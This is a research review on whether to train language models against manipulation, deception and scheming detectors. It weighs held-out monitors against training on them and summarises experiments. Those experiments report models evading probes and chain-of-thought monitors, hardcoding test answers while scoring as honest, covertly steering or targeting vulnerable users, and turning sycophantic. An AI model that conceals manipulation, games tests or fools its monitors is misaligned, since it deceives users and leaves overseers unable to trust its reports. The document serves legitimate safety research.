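*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a formula for this trade-off for monitors that detect scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Applied to manipulation, the formula distinguishes three kinds of model a company might end up with: sound models (probability a), detectable manipulators, whose tactics the detector catches (probability w), and concealing manipulators, whose tactics it misses (probability s).

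If training against the detector only removes the detectable manipulators, the probability of a concealing manipulator becomes s / (a + s), where a and s are the probabilities of a sound model and a concealing manipulator before training. Leaving false alarms aside, MacDermott's numbers give a = 0.10, s = 0.09 and w = 0.81, where w is the probability of a detectable manipulator. Training then raises the chance of a sound model from 10% to 53% and of a concealing one from 9% to 47%. Both go up because the models that the company could have caught are gone.

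The hope is that training does more than this and teaches models not to manipulate in general. The generalisation coefficient R measures how far it succeeds:

R = (ratio of sound to concealing models after training) / (the same ratio without training).

Training works as a pure filter if R is 1, favours sound models if R is higher, and favours concealment if R is lower. In MacDermott's pessimistic case, all 810 detectable manipulators learn to conceal, so the ratio of sound models to undetected manipulators falls from 100:90 to 100:900, and R is 0.1.

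After training only sound and concealing models remain, in the ratio R × a to s, so the probability of a concealing one is s / (Ra + s). This is no higher than the original s when Ra + s is at least 1. Since a + w + s = 1, the condition becomes

R ≥ 1 + w / a.

With MacDermott's numbers, R must be at least 9.1, which is a lot to expect of any training method. In the post's own, milder example, a monitor flags 60% of a developer's checkpoints, the developer assumes that at least 30% are aligned, and R must be at least 3. The post concludes that the developer should not train, because the developer has little evidence that training generalises that well.

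Under the formula, the case against training on the detector gets stronger as it flags more models, which seems backwards at first. If it flagged 10% of candidates and 80% were sound, an R of 1.125 would be enough. According to the post, more caught examples might make training against manipulation more effective if they all come from one checkpoint. But when many separately trained models manipulate, some of them will probably learn to conceal it under training pressure.

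The threshold of 9.1 applies to a company that would otherwise keep whatever model it got. Some companies could instead restart training after each detection, which, as a commenter on the post notes, acts as the pure filter (R = 1) if the attempts are independent. For them, training on the detector is better for avoiding concealed manipulation whenever R is above 1. The formula also treats only concealed manipulation as a loss. That suits scheming, where the fear is an unforeseen catastrophe, but a company that would release an openly manipulative chatbot anyway should accept a lower R, because open manipulation also harms its users.

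Nobody knows R for manipulation. The post suggests estimating it by training against some monitors and testing with others that seem uncorrelated, but notes that the result might not hold in situations the developer didn't measure. A commenter doubts that enough uncorrelated monitors exist, and says companies have an incentive to claim success, which is harder to dispute once the most obvious measuring tool no longer works. This problem is somewhat easier for manipulation than for scheming. Researchers cannot, by definition, pick out and study a scheming model that evades every monitor, but a manipulative reply that a judge misses still reaches a person, and a controlled experiment with users might reveal its effect.

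### Objections to holding detectors out

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives examples to support Neel Nanda's point that all training uses proxies for good behaviour. One is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model revises its answers to fit written principles, then trains on another model's ratings of how helpful, honest and harmless its answers are. The essay argues that methods like this have worked fairly well, since current models are helpful and honest in most contexts. Today's chatbots should be worse if training on proxies usually just taught models to hide bad behaviour.

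That is real evidence, but the essay's list of exceptions weakens it. Drawing on the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the essay says that current models oversell incomplete work, play down its problems and make their failures less obvious. One would expect these faults from training on a judge that reads the answer without checking the work. They are also close to manipulation, since they leave the user with a false belief about what the model has done.

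Training on a proxy can also improve the behavior it is meant to measure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models quickly evaded fixed activation probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, but behaved better when the researchers kept refitting the probes during training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used automated researchers to devise training methods against several safety benchmarks at once, and the best methods also reduced failures such as deception and sycophancy on a held-out benchmark. Neither result concerns manipulation detectors specifically. Both teams could claim an improvement only because they had measures they hadn't trained on, so the results support training on some detectors much more than training on all of them.

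In the discussion under *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the essay's author objects that parents don't often avoid teaching their children good behaviour just to keep a test of whether the rest of the upbringing worked. The author admits that this is "not a clean argument" and that parents perhaps should do it more. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because parents have other sources of information. Teachers, neighbours and other children see how a child behaves when the parents are away, and the parents did not shape what those people notice. A company that trains on its only manipulation detector has nothing comparable, except perhaps complaints from users, who may not realise they were manipulated.

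The deeper disagreement in that discussion is about what could replace a held-out test. The author thinks developers can judge a training method partly by reasoning about it, and might accept an evaluation that resembles the training signal if that let developers train out much more bad behaviour. A commenter replies that held-out measures are standard practice throughout machine learning, and that anyone who gives them up entirely should admit to being in a "break glass in case of emergency" situation. The commenter's argument is stronger, because developers can use reasoning to rank two methods, such as a blunt penalty and training on a written principle, but cannot use it to show afterwards that the chosen method worked.

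There is still a good case for some training against detectors, and it is stronger for manipulation than for scheming. One commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* argues that training on caught examples is a reasonable response to failures that happen often and do little harm each time, since people learn little from seeing the same failure again. Guilt appeals in a consumer chatbot fit this description well. The short post *Should you train against the monitor?* argues that the answer depends on how much safety comes from the model's alignment and how much from people's ability to monitor it. Its author gives about a 35% chance that a company should train against the monitor if it can deploy only one model, but calls this "not a robust opinion at all". The author also expects training to become more attractive as developers rely less on monitoring.

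### Using a result without penalising it

MacDermott's comparison and the formula for R both leave out much of what a developer can do with a bad result. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* says the developer should ideally first study the evidence and change the training process. If a companion app's model pleads with users because the reward counts minutes of conversation, the company can stop counting them. This removes the incentive for both guilt appeals and curiosity hooks, including any hook the detector misses.

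*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests another option, in which a judge describes the misbehaviour it finds at several levels of generality and the developer trains the model on a principle drawn from those descriptions. "Please don't leave, I need you!" might become "do not use guilt to keep someone talking", and then "let people end a conversation when they want to". The essay argues, as a judgement rather than a finding, that this should lead to less concealment than a plain penalty because the broader principle covers tactics the judge never flagged. A strict evaluation-only rule would forbid this method, but it should damage the detector less than training on a score for every reply, because a principle carries much coarser information.

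### Kokotajlo's minimum condition

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, takes a position that both camps could accept. Commenting on the same essay, he agrees that there is no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought. But he insists that the developer keep some held-out test and never train on it or on "anything remotely similar to it". Only then can the developer make a decent case that the model has not learned to fool the test. He would prefer several such tests to one.

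The condition about similarity matters most. Two detectors must count as similar if they miss the same manipulation, whatever they are built from. A company that trains on a GPT-based judge of guilt appeals and holds out a second GPT-based judge with a reworded prompt has met the condition in name only, because a tactic that gets past one will probably get past the other.

The condition may also be too demanding if read strictly. The essay's author replies that a model might not behave well in high-stakes situations if it is never trained on anything similar. The condition is even harder to meet for manipulation, since any detector is at least remotely similar to the human ratings that already shape a chatbot's replies. A company can realistically aim to hold out detectors that catch manipulation its training signals are known to miss, but not detectors that are completely unrelated to training.

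Kokotajlo proposes holding out the chain of thought. This works better for detecting scheming, which takes planning, than for detecting manipulation. A company worried about manipulation also needs to hold out other checks, such as ratings by people who never contributed to the reward, or tests over long conversations when training used single replies.

### Questions to ask about one detector

A company deciding what to do with a particular detector can work through these questions before any score reaches the training team:

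- What will the company do if the model fails? If it would release the model regardless, holding the detector out protects a measurement that nobody intends to use.
- How much does a pass change the odds? The company needs the pass rate for models it knows to be manipulative as well as for sound ones. It can train a few manipulative models on purpose to find out.
- What is the easiest way to pass? Staff can make the smallest edits that get flagged replies past the detector and ask people whether the edited replies still manipulate. If they mostly do, training is likely to find the same edits.
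- What else does training reward? A reward for engagement makes concealment pay, and the company should change that reward before it considers a penalty.
- How many candidates does the detector flag, and did they come from separate training runs? Widespread failure raises the R that training would need.
- How many models can the company afford to discard? If the answer is none, it cannot use the detector as a filter, and training becomes relatively more attractive.
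- What would be left to check the result? The remaining detector must be able to catch what this one misses, and the company should have tested that it can. If nothing would be left, Kokotajlo's condition decides the matter, and the company should hold this detector out.

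## What happened when models were trained against detectors

Training against detectors has produced both better-behaved models and models that evade the detector. The experiment closest to training against a manipulation detector is early and fairly small. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, to please simulated users, and used a model judge to try to keep manipulation out of the training data. Later experiments with lie detectors and activation probes measured more, but none studied manipulation.

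### Training on user approval, with a judge as filter

The method imitated a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, a second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers took the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, updated the chatbot, and started another round. They built four environments in which pleasing the user and serving the user could come apart:

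| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user has a harmful habit, such as gambling, and wants support for it | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
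| Political-questions | A user asks a loaded political question | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere except in action-advice. The harmful habits appeared within a few rounds.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini veto bad conversations, and tried this in four ways:

- A general prompt asked whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully, and the researchers discarded whatever the judge flagged.
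- A prompt with a list of written principles asked the same question, again with flagged conversations discarded.
- The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
- The judge used the general prompt, but its flagged replies went into training as bad examples.

The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every environment, and the benefits of the 5-point scale and the bad examples did not add up when the two were combined. In the booking task, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which Williams and colleagues consider harder to detect. Users who are lied to eventually discover that they have no ticket, but they may never notice that they were steered away from booking one.

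The judge had access to the tool's error message, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. It still missed much of the steering, which therefore stayed in the training data.

An invented example shows how a filter that removes lies can lead training to reinforce steering. Suppose that in a batch of 160 conversations the chatbot lies in 20 and gets a rating of 9, steers in 15 and gets a 7, and admits the error in 125 and gets a 4. Training keeps the ten best-rated conversations as good examples. Without a judge, all ten are lies. If a judge removes every lie but misses the steering, all ten are steering, so training reinforces only steering even though it made up just 9% of the batch.

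Training went wrong in another way in therapy-talk and political-questions. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that were left. The judge's accuracy on individual conversations therefore did not predict what the chatbot would learn from the whole set.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in the vetoes and also produced most of the harm figures. Its veto prompt was general, while its prompts for the figures covered particular behaviours, such as lying about a booking. The general prompt missed steering that the specific prompts caught, so a more specific veto might have worked better. Both kinds of prompt may also have missed some harm, in which case the published figures are too low.

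### Targeting a few users

In a second therapy-talk experiment, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep, described these susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them and behave properly with everyone else.

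The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even without notes that mentioned gullibility. In one variant, the notes distinguished the two groups only by favourite colour, and the chatbot learned even faster. In another, there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was susceptible from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of the others.

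A detector's average score can hide manipulation that targets a small group of users. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and a chatbot manipulates every susceptible user and nobody else. If 2% of users are susceptible, the detector flags 1.6% + 4.9% = 6.5% of conversations, compared with 5% for a chatbot that never manipulates. That difference is easy to mistake for noise. If the company tests susceptible users separately, the same detector flags 80% of their conversations.

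Williams and colleagues also ran their trained chatbots through public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often didn't change, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. These benchmarks were held out from training, but they failed to detect the misbehavior because their prompts did not resemble the situations in which the chatbot had learned it.

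When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, benchmark scores improved but the harm in therapy-talk barely fell. A company relying on those benchmarks would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations drawn from the same distribution as the training data, which in practice only the developer can do.

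The training had never involved written reasoning, but when the researchers asked the chatbot to reason in writing, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often its reasoning also showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This reasoning would have given a chain-of-thought monitor evidence of the problem, but a monitor that looked for hostile intent would have missed most of it.

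### How far the simulated users can be trusted

Parts of the setup are artificial, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The booking tool always fails, and users who take up a harmful habit in action-advice always enjoy it. Simulated users may also differ from people in unintended ways. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations and found that human users were less sycophantic than the chatbots, while simulated users were more sycophantic. A chatbot trained on simulated approval may therefore learn from users who are more agreeable than real people.

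Real feedback has similar faults, however. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a production chatbot, reports that models predicting users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct reward in RL. One reason was that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the predicted approval rewarded flattery. The developers kept these models only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. This doesn't show that real users would teach a chatbot to manipulate them, but the incentive Williams and colleagues simulated does exist.

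The finding has held up on other models. Williams and colleagues saw the same harms in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation increased in nine of ten comparisons. The absolute changes were often small. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches, for example, rose from 2.3% to at most 2.6%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 choices, so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond the simulation.

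Neither of these repeats had a detector in the training loop. The only evidence that a model switches from lying to steering under a veto still comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, one judge and simulated users. It shows that the switch can happen in a plausible setting, but gives little indication of how often a much stronger judge would allow it today.

### Lie detectors

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) knew whether each reply was a lie, which Williams and colleagues did not. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has a sheet of background facts for the chatbot, a question about them, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the sheet records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened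 lately. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the sheet.

Their detector was an activation probe, trained on 5% of the examples. It was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.993. The experiment imitated a company with two sorts of labeller: cheap ones, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive ones, who always check. The probe flagged suspicious answers for the expensive labellers, and this was its only influence on training. The resulting rewards were:

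| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| A lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| The truth | 1 |
| A lie that the detector catches | −1 |

These numbers determine how likely a simulated labeller is to prefer one answer to another. The labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. It should prefer a detected lie to the truth about 12% of the time under Cundy and Gleave's formula, although they report 5%.

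The rewards still favour a perfect liar, but not a careless one. If the detector's true positive rate is t, a lie chosen at random earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Random lying earns more than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only when t, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. Against a detector that catches 70% of lies, it earns −0.1. If a model lies often under such a detector and gains reward from it, it must have found lies that the detector misses.

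Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is on-policy, the model writes several answers to each question (eight in this experiment), and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which is off-policy, shifts the model towards the preferred answer in each of a fixed set of pairs, without the model writing any answers during training.

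With GRPO, once the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and nearly all of them evaded the detector. With DPO, the deceptive share stayed under 25% at realistic detector accuracies. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions, show the contrast:

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Answers that were lies |
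|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in 22% of its answers, so DPO's deception rate of just under 25% is no improvement. DPO mostly kept the model from becoming worse. On-policy training produced the most honest of the three models when the detector was very accurate, and the least honest when it was mediocre. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. In on-policy training, the model tries eight answers and is rewarded for those that score well, so it can find gaps in the detector. DPO provides only one fixed pair per question, which gives the model little information about which features of an answer made the difference.

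The strength of the KL penalty also affected how much the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies under a weak penalty, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The penalty reduced deception because it kept the model close to a reference model that was mostly honest. Under the weakest penalty, the answers also became so repetitive and strange that a person reading them would have known something was wrong.

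### Evasion and degradation

Training can harm a detector in two ways. In evasion, bad outputs come to score below the detector's fixed threshold. In degradation, the detector becomes less able to separate bad outputs from good ones at any threshold. The model that lied in 93% of its answers had mainly learned evasion. Almost all its lies scored below the threshold that Cundy and Gleave had used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but caused more false alarms. The share of outputs flagged doesn't show this, so a company should look at the whole distribution of scores.

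Raising a detector's sensitivity during training also raises its false positive rate. Catching more than 99% of lies meant wrongly flagging more than 10% of truthful answers. That is tolerable when an expensive labeller reviews each flag. Cundy and Gleave also tried counting every flag as a lie without review, so some truthful answers received a reward of −1. Deception was low with detectors that caught 80% to 90% of lies, but rose again at higher detection rates, as false alarms increased. Cundy and Gleave call these results preliminary. A company training against a manipulation judge would probably also lack reliable review, since even experts often disagree about which flags are correct.

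The threshold of 70% to 75% can vary with the reward model (the model that predicts labellers' preferences). In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a stronger reward model, and deception became dominant when the detector's true positive rate was below about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. More capable models may therefore need better detectors to stay honest. However, the probe also improved with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Training runs at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

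All of these tests drew the detector's examples and the training questions from the same dataset. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a follow-up from the same organisation, FAR.AI, reports that evasion is more likely when the training questions differ from those used to build the detector, or when the detector learned from answers that a different model wrote. Both conditions are normal in practice, and both hold when a manipulation classifier is built on one chatbot's replies and then applied to the next generation.

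### Probes as a penalty

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models with a reward that penalised replies a probe scored as deceptive. The models wrote Python functions and could see the test that would score their code, so they could hardcode the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

Such a penalty acts on the model less directly than one might think. For one reply y to a prompt x, the usual RL update is proportional to

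A(y) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes the reply, ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights, and A(y) measures how far the reply's reward exceeds the average. The probe's score changes only A(y). Training can make a low-scoring reply more likely, but it contains no term that tells the model to write the same reply with different activations. This is weaker protection than it sounds. The same is true of a chain-of-thought monitor used as a penalty, and OpenAI's model learned to evade one anyway. The algebra mainly suggests where evasion will appear, which is in the text the model writes.

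Some of the trained models evaded the probe in this way. They kept hardcoding answers, but in text that the probe scored as honest even when the researchers ran the probe on the original model's activations. By the end of training, these models often had lower deception scores than honest models. A company that chose the checkpoint with the lowest score would have picked a model that hardcoded answers.

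When the probe penalty and the KL penalty were both strong enough, training produced honest versions of all four models that Taufeeque and colleagues tried. These passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat. Refitting the probes during training made little difference, whereas the method in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* depended on it. The two results are hard to reconcile without an experiment that varies both the task and the refitting.

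Other probe experiments had similarly mixed results. In *Steering RL Training*, by ariaw and colleagues, a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating on programming problems in every run, and did better than a monitor designed to be right 90% of the time. The researchers suspect that the probe picked up early signs of cheating. A minority of runs still showed signs of evasion. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), every run ended in reward hacking while the probe's score sat at its minimum. The paper concludes that a monitor used in training needs a separate check on behaviour.

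### Probes that decline without a penalty

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained models with no probe in the reward, in a setting where hardcoding earned the highest reward. As the models learned to hardcode, general-purpose deception probes became worse at detecting it, and their AUROC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The lower figure is worse than chance, meaning that the probe tended to rate cheating as more honest than honest work. Taufeeque and colleagues call this representation drift, in which training changes how a model represents a concept internally and a probe fitted to the old representation becomes less accurate.

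The models' stated opinions moved in the same direction. They endorsed hardcoding as acceptable in 10% to 40% of their answers before training and in 45% to 65% afterwards. The models seem to have come to represent hardcoding as legitimate, which left less for a deception probe to detect. General probes that the researchers fitted after training also failed. But a probe fitted to examples of hardcoding separated the two kinds of solution perfectly (AUROC 1.00), so the information needed to distinguish them was still present in the models.

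Adding the probe penalty did not increase the drift. A held-out probe can become useless through training unrelated to it, as the chain-of-thought monitor did on the maths and Lean tasks. Checking the probe's accuracy requires fresh labelled examples for the behaviour in question, and the date of the last check matters as much as the record of who has used the probe.

The same thing may happen to a manipulation probe. A companion app's model trained on long conversations might come to represent guilt appeals as ordinary affection, and a probe built to detect manipulation would then classify them as harmless. No experiment described here has tested this. Changes in activations would not affect a judge that reads only the replies, but changes in wording could.

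Penalties may still cause additional drift in harder cases. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner explicitly rewarded models for harmful output that a probe failed to flag. They then ran identical text through the original and trained models to measure how much of the evasion came from changes in the activations, and found that about 30% did. Their models had no honest way to earn the reward, so the pressure to evade the probe was much greater than a developer would normally apply.

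### Feature rewards

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of language models, obtained one of the better results. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model makes up) in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes finds factual claims and estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model must decide in a separate exchange whether to keep, retract or correct it. Another pair scores the retraction or correction, and that score contributes to the reward.

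The researchers took two precautions against evasion. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the reward. They also multiplied the probe's score by ratings of the text's legibility and relevance, so that illegible or irrelevant text with a good probe score received little reward.

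The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but that is the combined effect of the trained model and the probes running alongside it:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into a text make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections fix the original false claims | 13 |

Attaching the same probes to the original model and inserting its corrections, with no training, gave a reduction of roughly 31%. More than half of the benefit was therefore available without training on a probe. This is encouraging for a company that wants to keep a detector out of training, because it can use the detector on live conversations instead.

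The improvement appears to be real. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, graded the claims, and the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become evasive. The reward probes also worked equally well on the trained model's activations and on the frozen copy's, though the researchers checked this on only one run and say that more training might change this. Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so any systematic error in its grading would affect both the reward and the result.

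### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

Whether the model had an honest way to earn a high reward explains more of these results than any property of the detectors. A model that is unsure of a fact can say so, and a model with a programming problem can often solve it. In both cases, honest behaviour earned a high reward and the models learned it. Gupta and Jenner removed every honest option, and training produced evasion. The booking task also left no honest way to earn a high rating, because the tool always failed and users disliked hearing about it. Once the judge had blocked the lie, steering earned the highest reward of the remaining behaviours. A company in that position would do better to fix the tool, or to stop penalising the chatbot for reporting bad news, than to look for a stricter judge.

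The detector's accuracy comes next, but only on the replies the model writes during training. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90% on the relevant kind of text. A rate measured on a public test set is a poor substitute, because the model will write things the test set doesn't contain. In *Steering RL Training*, a probe with 80% accuracy beat a monitor with 90% accuracy, which suggests that where a detector makes errors matters more than how many it makes. If the errors are concentrated on one tactic, training keeps rewarding the model for using it, which doesn't happen when the errors are random.

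A model finds the detector's errors faster when it explores more widely and when the KL penalty holding it to its starting point is weaker. Off-policy training limits exploration but usually gives a weaker model. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a strong KL penalty, since recent methods for training reasoning models use increasingly weak ones. A rule that depends on off-policy training or a strong KL penalty is therefore likely to come under commercial pressure.

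Cundy and Gleave also recommend held-out monitoring to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training. For their own measure outside the reward, they used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the sheet of facts, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

### No context sheet for manipulation

Checking a reply against a fact sheet can't settle whether it is manipulative. A reply can appeal to a user's guilt or steer them away from a booking without saying anything false, so even an excellent lie detector could miss it.

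Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, come closer than most to a substitute. They studied customer-service chatbots whose operators had given them a hidden sales goal. In one scenario, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers first recorded what each model recommended over 20 attempts with no goal, then made the other option the operator's goal. If the recommendation changed, the goal had caused the change. This baseline works much like a context sheet for judging whether a chatbot is pushing something. Two annotators who labelled 300 replies agreed closely on that question (Cohen's kappa of 0.90).

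Agreement was lower on whether the push exploited the customer's situation, with a kappa of 0.69. Exploitation was also hard to detect. Classifiers that the researchers trained to distinguish exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk were 79% accurate, while judges given only a prompt averaged 62% at best. The researchers tested only on replies where their two labelling models agreed, so these figures exclude the disputed cases. The classifiers were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability that weren't in their training data.

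These classifiers are much less accurate than the probe that kept Cundy and Gleave's models honest, which caught about 90% of lies with a false positive rate of about 1%. Half of the replies in Jiang and colleagues' test sets are exploitative, so a classifier with 79% accuracy that caught 90% of those would wrongly flag 32% of the others. Nobody trained a chatbot against these classifiers, but the evidence from lie detectors suggests that on-policy training against one of them would be unlikely to work.

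The KL penalty is also less of a safeguard here, because a commercial chatbot's reference model may already have the habits the company wants to remove.

A company that has trained against a judge could also measure the effect on users' choices, as Akbulut and colleagues did with real-world stakes. If the judge flags less but users' choices shift as much as before, the chatbot may have switched to tactics the judge misses, or it may have been persuading users legitimately all along. People would have to read the conversations to tell which, and they will disagree about some.

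## What holding a detector out costs

A developer who keeps a manipulation detector out of training gives up a fix that sometimes works. Until the developer finds another fix, users will keep getting manipulative replies that training against the detector might have removed. Good labels go unused in training, the training team needs its own detectors, and a release may have to wait while engineers look for the cause of a bad result.

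One of the fuller public records of these drawbacks concerns sycophancy, which is sometimes a form of manipulation. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may win approval by exploiting quirks in its human raters instead of giving better answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

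OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI was researching related behaviours, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no sycophancy test. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

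OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy detector to hold out, so this was not a failure of evaluation-only testing. The episode does suggest that users' approval is a poor substitute for a detector, since the trial users may well have liked the update partly because it flattered them. It also suggests that holding a detector out can have a smaller downside than it seems, because ordinary training had been suppressing much of the sycophancy without a dedicated score, though nobody noticed when it stopped doing so.

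Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. A detector that can block a launch is more useful than one whose results are only reported. It is also more tempting to train on, because a team that wants to launch has a strong reason to raise the score.

### Rewarding GPT-5 for a low sycophancy score

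OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, about fourteen weeks after the rollback. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy, using conversations that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, and made the score part of the training reward. It had found that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than training. The results were good:

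| Model | Where OpenAI measured it | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fixed test conversations | 0.145 |
| GPT-5 main model | Fixed test conversations | 0.052 (64% lower) |
| GPT-5 thinking model | Fixed test conversations | 0.040 (72% lower) |
| GPT-5 main model | Live traffic, free users | 69% lower than GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 main model | Live traffic, paid users | 75% lower than GPT-4o |

If OpenAI had held the scorer out and found no other remedy, users might have kept receiving all the sycophantic replies that disappeared, about 70% of the earlier total. That is a rough upper limit, and the true share would probably have been lower, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways that may also have reduced sycophancy. The card has no result for a version of GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy reward, so the reward's own effect can't be determined from these figures.

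It is harder to tell what independent check OpenAI had left. The card's section on sycophancy does not identify the grader behind the results or say whether it also supplied the reward. The live measurement used real messages, so the improvement was not confined to the test conversations. But if the same grader supplied both the reward and the results, no row of the table would show the sycophancy it misses. A model that stopped praising bad plans and instead left out their drawbacks might no longer look sycophantic. The company still had its user trials, which had favoured the wrong version in April, and its expert testers, whom it had promised to take more seriously.

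A new test in October 2025 provided a partial check on a related trait. After launching GPT-5, OpenAI had reported "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. It then wrote new test conversations on the subject and ran the August version of GPT-5 on them. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives that version a score of 0.507, where 1 would mean that every reply was acceptable. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low score doesn't contradict the earlier claim, but it does show that a new test can reveal many faults in a model that had looked better on older measures.

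By 3 October OpenAI had updated the model, and its score on the same test rose to 0.976. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company explains that it wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them both to teach the model and to track its progress. It reported three results for emotional reliance:

| Measure | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
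|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Previous GPT-5 | 94% (from 50% of replies to 3%) |
| Estimate from live traffic | Previous GPT-5 | About 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% |

The comparison with GPT-4o shows the smallest fall, though it should show the largest if the August GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o. The clinicians may have rated harder conversations, and across all the sensitive topics they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, one would expect this gap when a developer trains and measures with the same guide. The choice of test cases probably exaggerated the automated result too, because a test built from one model's failures will make an equally good model look better if that model fails in different conversations.

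The clinicians come closest to an independent check, but OpenAI drew them from a network whose members also wrote ideal replies for the project.

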